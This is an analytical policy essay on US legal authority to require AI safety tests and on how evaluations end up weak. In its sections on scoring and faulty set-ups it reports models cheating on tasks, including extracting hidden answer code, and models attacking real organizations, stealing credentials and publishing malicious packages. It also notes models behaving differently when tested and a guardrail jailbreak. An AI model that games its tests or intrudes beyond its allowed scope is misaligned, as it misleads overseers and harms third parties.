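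But the salt producer only had to describe its own conduct, while a company running a new biology test would have to produce facts that nobody knew before. Congress can explicitly authorize an agency to order that kind of work, as it did in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency require manufacturers to test chemicals using methods the agency specifies. Section 705 has no comparable language, so the company would have the better argument.

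The power to inspect property might be more useful to the government. If a model's weights count as property, officials could claim a right to examine them and run their own tests. This would give the government access to the model but no control over which tests the company's staff run.

### Is section 705 in force?

Section 705 was in force in early December 2026, but it was due to expire on December 11. Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records a lapse from October to November. Congress then renewed it until January 30, 2026. A few of the Act's provisions never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among them.

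The annual defense law of December 2025 moved the Act's expiry date to September 30, 2026. The latest extension, in Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, moved it to December 11. The President signed that law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Another short extension of the Defense Production Act seems likely. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm's update from December 3, reports that the White House budget office was preparing for a new stopgap funding bill through March 31. The update does not mention the Act, but Congress could easily extend it in the same bill, as it did in September. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a longer extension, until September 2031.

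A lapse might not end the power immediately. Section 705 entitles the President to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." The government could rely on those words to keep collecting reports. But an AI company facing a costly demand could argue in court that the expiry clause ends section 705 itself, including the two-year period.

### The argument that no authority exists

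In May 2026, when the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law examined three laws that might support one. They concluded in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that none was likely to work.

Ball and Frazier thought courts would probably reject two of the statutes as a basis for a review system. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict transactions involving foreign interests after he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it is a poor fit for an American company testing its own model in its own data center. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the President wartime powers over communications networks, which have little to do with AI evaluations.

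They took the Defense Production Act more seriously. Title I lets the President make companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Title III lets him use loans and grants to encourage the production of critical goods. Title VII, which contains section 705, is a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help the government administer the rest of the Act. In their view, section 705's power to collect information exists to find weak points in supply chains that matter in war or a similar emergency. They argued that a general review of AI models has little direct connection to a particular defense effort, and that forcing a company to hand over a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of the Act.

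Title I might still support a narrow testing requirement. The Pentagon could order a model for military use and write a specific test into the contract. This would resemble a purchasing rule, except that the company could not refuse the order. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that defense officials have threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, though their aim was to let the military use the company's products without its approval. Some experts called that use of the law unprecedented and expected legal challenges.

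That threat prompted an analysis in Lawfare, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) excerpted in February. The analysis argued that the Act "already applies to AI" and cited Biden's order as the precedent. It is the closest thing to a published reply to Ball and Frazier, although it appeared before their article. BIS acted on the same view when it used the Act to survey AI companies and then proposed regular reporting. If the government could require those reports, the Act must cover at least some information about AI models.

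The order is a limited precedent because President Trump revoked it before any court was known to have ruled on it, and because it concerned reports on tests that companies had already run. The Lawfare analysis itself warned that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's main powers, designed for steel mills and tank factories, fit poorly with a dispute over AI safeguards. Others have objected to the whole approach. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called on Congress to define the Act's uses more narrowly and to require congressional approval for new interpretations.

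One of Ball and Frazier's objections has weakened since they wrote. On June 5, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. This makes it easier to argue that frontier models are part of the industrial base for national defense, and that the government needs to know how reliable they are. But that only helps show that the information is relevant, and a power to collect information still wouldn't let the government order experiments.

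Ball and Frazier are therefore probably right about mandatory vetting, and the other side is probably right about reporting existing results. Neither position supports a government order to run a specific test. Ball and Frazier also left out of their list export controls, which the Commerce Department used about five weeks later to stop two models.

### How Commerce cut off Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. The government uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. This one covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

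Mythos was Anthropic's most capable line of models, and Fable was a version with extra guardrails for public use. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

The dispute began with a jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. It also said the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign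 access* (2026).

Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Required a license for any foreign person's access to Mythos and Fable | Anthropic disabled both for all users |
| June 26 | Exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 | Selected US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline |
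| June 30 | Withdrew the license requirement for both models | Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day |

In the June 26 letter, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners. Four days later, he posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." It is unclear what that analysis involved. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order with a disclaimer that its testing provisions did not create a preclearance requirement.

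The Center's tests seem to have had little influence on these decisions. Chris Fall, the Center's director at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Transformer describes the outcome as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the President. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, rather than the Center, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The Center has published no findings that explain why access was cut off or restored.

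### The legal basis for the cutoff

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

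Mayer Brown says the government's reasoning is new in several ways. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item.

The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. But BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access. The government would probably not need the bill if it already had that authority, although courts are usually cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that have not passed.

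Finally, the military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. The government had some factual basis for concern, since the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. That might justify strict controls on China and Russia, but it does not explain why an Anthropic engineer from Canada needed a license.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued over the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority. Such suits are difficult because Congress exempted most actions under the 2018 law from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. A challenger generally has to show that the department acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution. The government also withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, which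 probably gave the court less reason to decide the question.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government may not need to issue an order, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows. OpenAI previewed the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, released it in late June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It launched the model fully to the public later. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, though no known license requirement applied to GPT-5.6.

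OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers," according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. A company may find it easier to accept more testing than a government list of approved customers, so testing is a natural concession to offer in a negotiation.

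### How a power to block can produce a test

The power to block a model is different from the power to require a particular test. Under the June 12 letter, Commerce could stop foreigners from using Mythos, but the letter is not known to have required Anthropic to run a particular evaluation. Anthropic could have left the models offline without testing anything.

Most companies would rather negotiate. Suppose a company loses $20 million for each day its model is offline and expects a block to last 18 days, as Anthropic's did. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing a test will lead to a block, refusing has an expected cost of $36 million. The company would agree to a $10 million test even if it was certain that a court would eventually strike the block down.

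Anthropic's settlement shows how much such bargaining can achieve. When Lutnick lifted the controls on two of its models, he wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The published terms do not name any test, but "protocols and standards" could easily come to include one.

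Commerce could also use export controls more formally. Licenses can carry conditions, so BIS could allow foreign access to a model only if the developer ran a specified test and submitted the results. The developer could refuse, but it would not get the license.

A published rule could have a similar effect without negotiation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and control models that have them. Export rules already define some computer chips by measured performance. If BIS defined controlled models by their score on a hacking benchmark, a developer would have to run that benchmark to find out whether it needed a license. In practice, BIS would be choosing a test for nearly every large developer, because nearly all have foreign customers or employees.

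These approaches all depend on the department's disputed view that a model is controlled technology and that remote use is an export. They also work best for dangers involving foreign access. A test of whether a model gives American teenagers harmful advice, for example, would have little to do with export controls.

Bargaining has other disadvantages compared with a testing law. Officials can ask different companies for different tests, and the public may never learn what they asked for. Both sides may want a quick result once a popular model is offline, which favors a short test over a thorough one. The government can also lose its leverage when it lifts the block, unless the company believes the government would impose another.

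### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can punish a company for lying about its tests. It enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a developer falsely advertised that it had tested a model for biological risks, the FTC could bring a case.

The FTC's authority over deceptive claims does not let it choose tests in advance. A company makes no false claim if it says nothing about biological risks, or if it truthfully says it asked the model 20 biology questions, even if 20 questions are far too few. The FTC could object if the company presented that test as proof that the model was safe, because companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. The company could avoid the problem by making a more modest claim.

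The FTC has more control over a company that has already broken the rules. In 2024, it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of gender and racial bias. The resulting order barred the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it had competent and reliable testing to support them. An order like this can set a standard for evidence, but only for the one company the FTC has already acted against.

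The FTC could also argue that releasing a dangerous model without adequate tests is unfair, even if the company made no false claims. It would have to show that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. The argument might work after an AI agent had emptied customers' bank accounts. It would be much harder to use against an unreleased model that might help someone build a weapon.

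On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In an investigation, the FTC can demand records and written answers, so it could learn which tests the companies ran and whether their public statements were accurate, but it cannot make them run new tests.

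### What a court would ask

If the government ordered a test under one of these laws, a court would first ask whether Congress had authorized it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance, especially if it has found that power in an old statute. The doctrine would be an obvious objection to a system for vetting all frontier models, because AI is a huge industry and the Defense Production Act dates from 1950. Congress is also still debating whether to require evaluations, which makes it harder to argue that it has already done so.

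A smaller demand would be easier to defend. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered few companies and cost them little, so a court might not consider it a major question. An order to run one hacking test would fall in between. The government would probably emphasize national security, where courts have traditionally deferred more to the President.

That argument has limits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, even though the President had declared national emergencies. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so the doctrine's reach in this area is unsettled. But the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, which could also defeat an attempt to read a testing power into the word "information."

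The government also cannot count on courts to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. Courts often did so under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find that Congress gave an agency some discretion. Section 705 lets the President seek information that is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion," so he would probably have considerable freedom to decide which facts he needs, but a judge would decide whether ordering a company to run an experiment counts as obtaining information.

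The change also matters for export controls. Commerce's view that remote use of a model is an export conflicts with its earlier opinions, and courts tend to give less weight to an interpretation that an agency has changed.

A company could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, but stricter when a business has to take a position on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

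A company would have a relatively weak free-speech objection to filing a confidential report that its model solved 12 of 41 hacking tasks, because the report is factual and the company does not have to publish it. The objection would be much stronger against a public report on whether the model's answers are politically biased. It also applies more directly to reporting a result than to running the test, so a company that won on free-speech grounds might still have to run the test if a valid law required it.

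## Can a company satisfy a testing rule with a weak evaluation?

A company can satisfy a testing rule with a weak evaluation if the rule does not specify how thorough the test must be. For example, a company that has to check its model's hacking ability could give the model ten puzzles, with one attempt at each and no tools, and truthfully report that the model solved none. That would meet the rule, but officials would learn almost nothing about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

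An evaluation can be weak because the company meant to deceive, because it rushed, or because the question about the AI model is hard to answer even after months of careful work. Someone who sees only the final score usually cannot tell which reason applies.

### Too little elicitation

A company can get a low score by putting little effort into elicitation, for example by not letting the model work for long. Evaluators normally limit the tokens a model can use on each task to keep costs down. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model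 with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a company's danger threshold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect in hours. The institute estimated how long a hacking task could be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before the best models' success rate fell below 80%. The limit was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model AISI tested could finish its 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

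The Center's one-million-token budget for hacking puzzles raises the same concern, although the Center counts tokens differently from AISI.

More effort does not always change the result. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones. These were the average gains for six models on five benchmarks:

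| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
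| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from typical budgets that are already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models had reached their limit within the ordinary budget.

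No single token budget is enough for every test, so an evaluator has to check whether the score is still rising when the tokens run out. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it disclosed that the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. If a company reports only the score, readers may assume that the model could do no better.

Companies' promises about other kinds of elicitation, such as further training, tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to "concerted efforts at capability elicitation" that match the resources of likely attackers. The review gave this commitment 75%, a fairly good mark, but noted that the company had not explained what resources it assumed attackers would have or how much computing power it would spend on further training. Without those details,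 the company could spend either an afternoon or a month on elicitation and still claim to have met the commitment.

### Too few attempts

A model with a 5% chance of success on each try, like the one in the earlier software-flaw example, will probably fail all of its first ten tries. Over 100 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A hurried tester who stops after ten tries can therefore miss a success that an attacker who makes 100 tries will almost certainly get.

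If a model fails *n* times in a row, the highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the result comes from setting the chance of that many failures at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | Success rate the model could still have (95% upper bound) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
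| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | About 1 in 5 million |

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. In that case the evaluator needs more tasks, because repeating the same ones would give the same results.

Cost is a weak reason for running so few attempts at automated tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000, and 300 attempts at each would cost about $300,000. A large developer can afford either, though someone also has to read at least some of the results.

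A model can also get more than one chance within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers after a first attempt, which raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 when they did not. Attackers often get this kind of feedback, because they can see whether an exploit works. A test that accepts only one answer could therefore understate how much a model would help them.

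### Easy or irrelevant tasks

A company could weaken an evaluation by making the tasks too easy or too hard, depending on what it wants to show. To make safeguards look strong, it could send the model only openly malicious requests, a test that would have made GLM-5.2 look much safer than it was. It could also make a model look incapable by choosing tasks so hard that every model fails them.

A test can also measure something only loosely related to the danger. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, describes one company's biological and chemical testing in terms of four benchmarks of dangerous knowledge. Such knowledge matters, but answering questions about a virus doesn't show that a model could help an untrained person grow one.

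For some abilities, researchers do not agree on what to measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares methods of measuring how persuasive AI models are. The eight reliable methods ranked the same 15 models differently, with an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On one method, more capable models tended to score worse because they more often refused to argue for a false claim. A company could choose the method that made its model look least persuasive and still reasonably defend that choice.

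### Testing a different model from the one people use

Companies often start testing before they finish training. If a company tests an early version and then trains the model further, the released version may have abilities that the test missed. The Future of Life Institute checked whether companies said they had run their final tests on the version they released. Some companies had said so, and the institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for others.

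Sometimes the difference lies in the software around the model. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive product, GPT-5.4 Pro. It published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a forum post by Parv Mahajan and a colleague, pointed out the gap. They noticed it after accidentally running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version, which cost them $6,000 and produced much higher scores than they expected.

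Mahajan and the colleague later added a correction saying that the Pro products are probably the Thinking models with extra software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best, and that OpenAI had handled them this way since at least o3-pro in 2025. A commenter understood OpenAI's view to be that a model that is safe to release is also safe with such software added, because the original tests should already account for malicious users who build such software themselves.

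That argument works only if the original tests included comparable effort. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 system card that running attempts in parallel could raise scores, and said it had tested the Pro version on biology because the Thinking version was close to a danger threshold. For GPT-5.4, it published Pro's scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, including 83.3% on a set of abstract puzzles, but no separate safety results, though it may have run safety tests privately. According to the website 4o4 AI, the system card for the later GPT-5.5 does describe how OpenAI evaluated the Pro version.

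Academic research has a similar problem, even though no testing rule gives researchers a reason to cheat. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and found that most of them tested models well behind the best available at the time. The gap was smaller in papers that gave their test dates, so the study's estimates of missing dates may explain part of it. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they are not accusing anyone of bad faith and mention slow publication and limited access to models as possible causes.

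### Moving thresholds and selective reporting

Many companies promise to add protections or delay a release if a model crosses a danger threshold. A company that sets the threshold after seeing the model's score can always put it just above that score. Even if the company sets the threshold in advance, it can still report only its most favorable run.

A company might set a threshold of 20% on a test of 40 questions. A model that answers 25% of such questions correctly in the long run should cross it, but by chance it will score below 20% about 18% of the time. If the company runs the test four times with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, the reported score will be accurate, but it will fall below the threshold about 55% of the time.

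Scoring rules matter just as much, as METR (2026), an independent evaluation organization, found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon," which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these cases:

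| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, because the estimate exceeds the test's reliable range |

A company under a testing rule could have reported any of these figures and defended its choice. METR published all three and warned that none was a robust measurement. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

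Cheating is common enough to affect other tests. AISI analyzed its own cyber evaluations and found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. An evaluator who never checks for cheating may report a score that is a poor measure of the model's ability.

METR's work also shows that selective reporting is possible even when the tester is independent. OpenAI gave METR unusually good access, including a "railfree" version of the model and its unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this review and could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

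### Faulty set-ups

Evaluators sometimes build a test that does not work as they think it does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the company told its models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, they did have access. In six test runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organizations:

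- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found a real company with the same name and attacked it instead. It took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them, which belonged to a security company.
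- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

The main harm was to the organizations, but the fault also made the tests less informative. In two of the three incidents, the models struggled to reach their intended target. If they had stopped there, an evaluator who looked only at the score might have concluded that they could not hack it, when the problem was the test environment.

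The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. Fortune (2026) reports that the company began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs for signs of internet access. It acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs during the tests or reading more transcripts could have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner.

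This looks like carelessness rather than bad faith. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want its models to attack strangers, and it disclosed the incidents even though the two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed them. Still, two specialist companies missed the fault for about three months. The six runs were a tiny share of those Anthropic reviewed, but Anthropic looked for only one kind of fault, so the review cannot show how often others occur.

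### When a careful test cannot settle the question

Some tests are weak even though the people running them did nearly everything right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They registered the trial's main measure in advance, and the people judging the results did not know which group a participant was in.

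Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. A company could still report this as evidence that AI did not help.

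The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they combined the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range again included no benefit.

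The participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate.

If a rule required a trial with human participants but set no minimum size, a company could comply by running a very small one. Earlier public laboratory studies often had ten participants or fewer. A trial that small would almost certainly find no significant difference unless AI had an enormous effect.

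The difficulty extends beyond biology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when a user asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

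### Rushed tests and missing reports

Complaints about rushed testing predate all the federal agreements now in force. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before the launch. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had taken months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. This explanation is reasonable for hacking puzzles, which computers can run and score in large numbers, but less convincing for tests that depend on people, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials.

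Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. It said it delayed the report because the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report. According to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*, a spokesperson explained that the model "is not a frontier model."

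OpenAI's explanation may have been fair, since a model weaker than ones the company has already tested probably adds little danger. But OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as frontier models. If a testing rule covers only frontier models and doesn't define the term clearly, companies can avoid tests by saying their models don't qualify.

These cases show that companies put launch dates ahead of publishing safety results. They are weaker evidence that companies put launch dates ahead of safety itself, because a company may have run its tests without publishing a report. A report published on time may also describe poor tests.

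### Telling bad faith from haste and difficulty

A company acts in bad faith if it avoids a better test because it expects a bad result. A company in a hurry might accept the bad result but doesn't make time to find it. When the difficulty is scientific, no one has a clearly better test to offer. All three can lead to the same weak evaluation:

| Weakness | Honest difficulty | Haste | Bad faith |
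|---|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | The score is still rising at the largest budget the tester can afford | Staff copy the usual limit without checking it | Staff know that a larger budget would push the score past a threshold |
| Few participants or attempts | Each trial takes weeks of human work | The launch date leaves no time for more | Staff stop as soon as they have a reassuring result |
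| Earlier version of the model | Human trials take longer than the gap between versions | Nobody repeats the tests on the final version | Staff choose the earlier version because it is weaker |
| Disputed scoring | Experts disagree on how to treat cheating | Nobody reads the transcripts | Staff choose the rule after comparing the results |

None of the cases described here shows that a company chose a weak test to hide a danger. Haste and the difficulty of testing are enough to explain most of them. But a weak test that misses a danger by accident is as dangerous to the public as one designed to miss it, so a rule that punished only deliberate evasion would leave much of the problem unsolved.

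### Do companies have their own reasons to test well?

Developers can argue that they would test carefully even if the law didn't require it. Anthropic says it needs to understand in detail what a model can do in order to design safeguards and release the model safely. Companies also use their most capable models internally, so a developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability puts its own systems at risk. A serious accident could also bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws.

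Some of their behavior supports this argument. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The delay is better evidence than a promise because delaying a flagship product is expensive. But the government had blocked two of Anthropic's models two months earlier, and fear of the same treatment may have influenced OpenAI as much as its test results did.

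The same article reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model called Model 2. This is weaker evidence of caution, because Anthropic was already using the model heavily for its own work. A rule that requires tests only before a public release would not cover this internal use.

Leading developers also publish a lot. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards and updates well into autumn 2026, including one for a specialized cyber model. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, according to the Associated Press. These practices make the companies' tests easier to criticize, but the companies still decide what to publish and which outsiders to give access.

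The record is much worse for some other developers. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the grades that a panel of seven experts had given nine companies. In risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside testing, the grades were:

| Grade | Companies |
|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ | Meta |
| D− | xAI |
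| F | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |

The panel gave Anthropic credit for strong elicitation and OpenAI for strong outside testing. It criticized xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could do AI research, and for having no procedure that tied release decisions to whether a model had crossed a threshold. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, and its grades depend on what companies disclose, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy. Even so, the grades vary too widely to support the idea that self-interest alone makes every developer test well.

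The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and some cited competitors. Competition is probably also when a company's own reasons to test well are weakest, because a rival is about to launch and a bad result would mean a delay. Those reasons are also weaker for biological risks than for hacking, because most victims of a biological attack would never have bought the company's product.

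## What would make a weak evaluation visible?

A weak evaluation becomes visible when a company has to record how it tested a model, and someone who doesn't depend on the company can check that record or repeat the test. No remedy now in use or under discussion covers every kind of failure:

| Remedy | What it would expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed public report | Small token budgets, few attempts, tests on an early version | Tests the company never ran, runs it left out, false statements |
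| Review of transcripts | Cheating by the model, broken set-ups | Tasks that were too easy or irrelevant |
| Repeat test by an outsider | Poor elicitation, flattering scoring | Dangers that neither tester looked for |
| Evaluator inside the company | Canceled tests, staff choosing a method after seeing the results | Whatever the company keeps from the evaluator |

### What NIST's drafts ask for

NIST's most detailed advice on testing for dangerous abilities is a voluntary draft called AI 800-1. The Center released the second version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025, partly to carry out the section of President Biden's order that called for red-teaming guidelines.

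NIST advises developers to get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting the prompts, improving the software around it or training it further. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, NIST says developers should allow for that gap when they interpret the score. It also advises them to test at several stages, including after they build the model into a product, and to check whether the test questions overlap with the training data.

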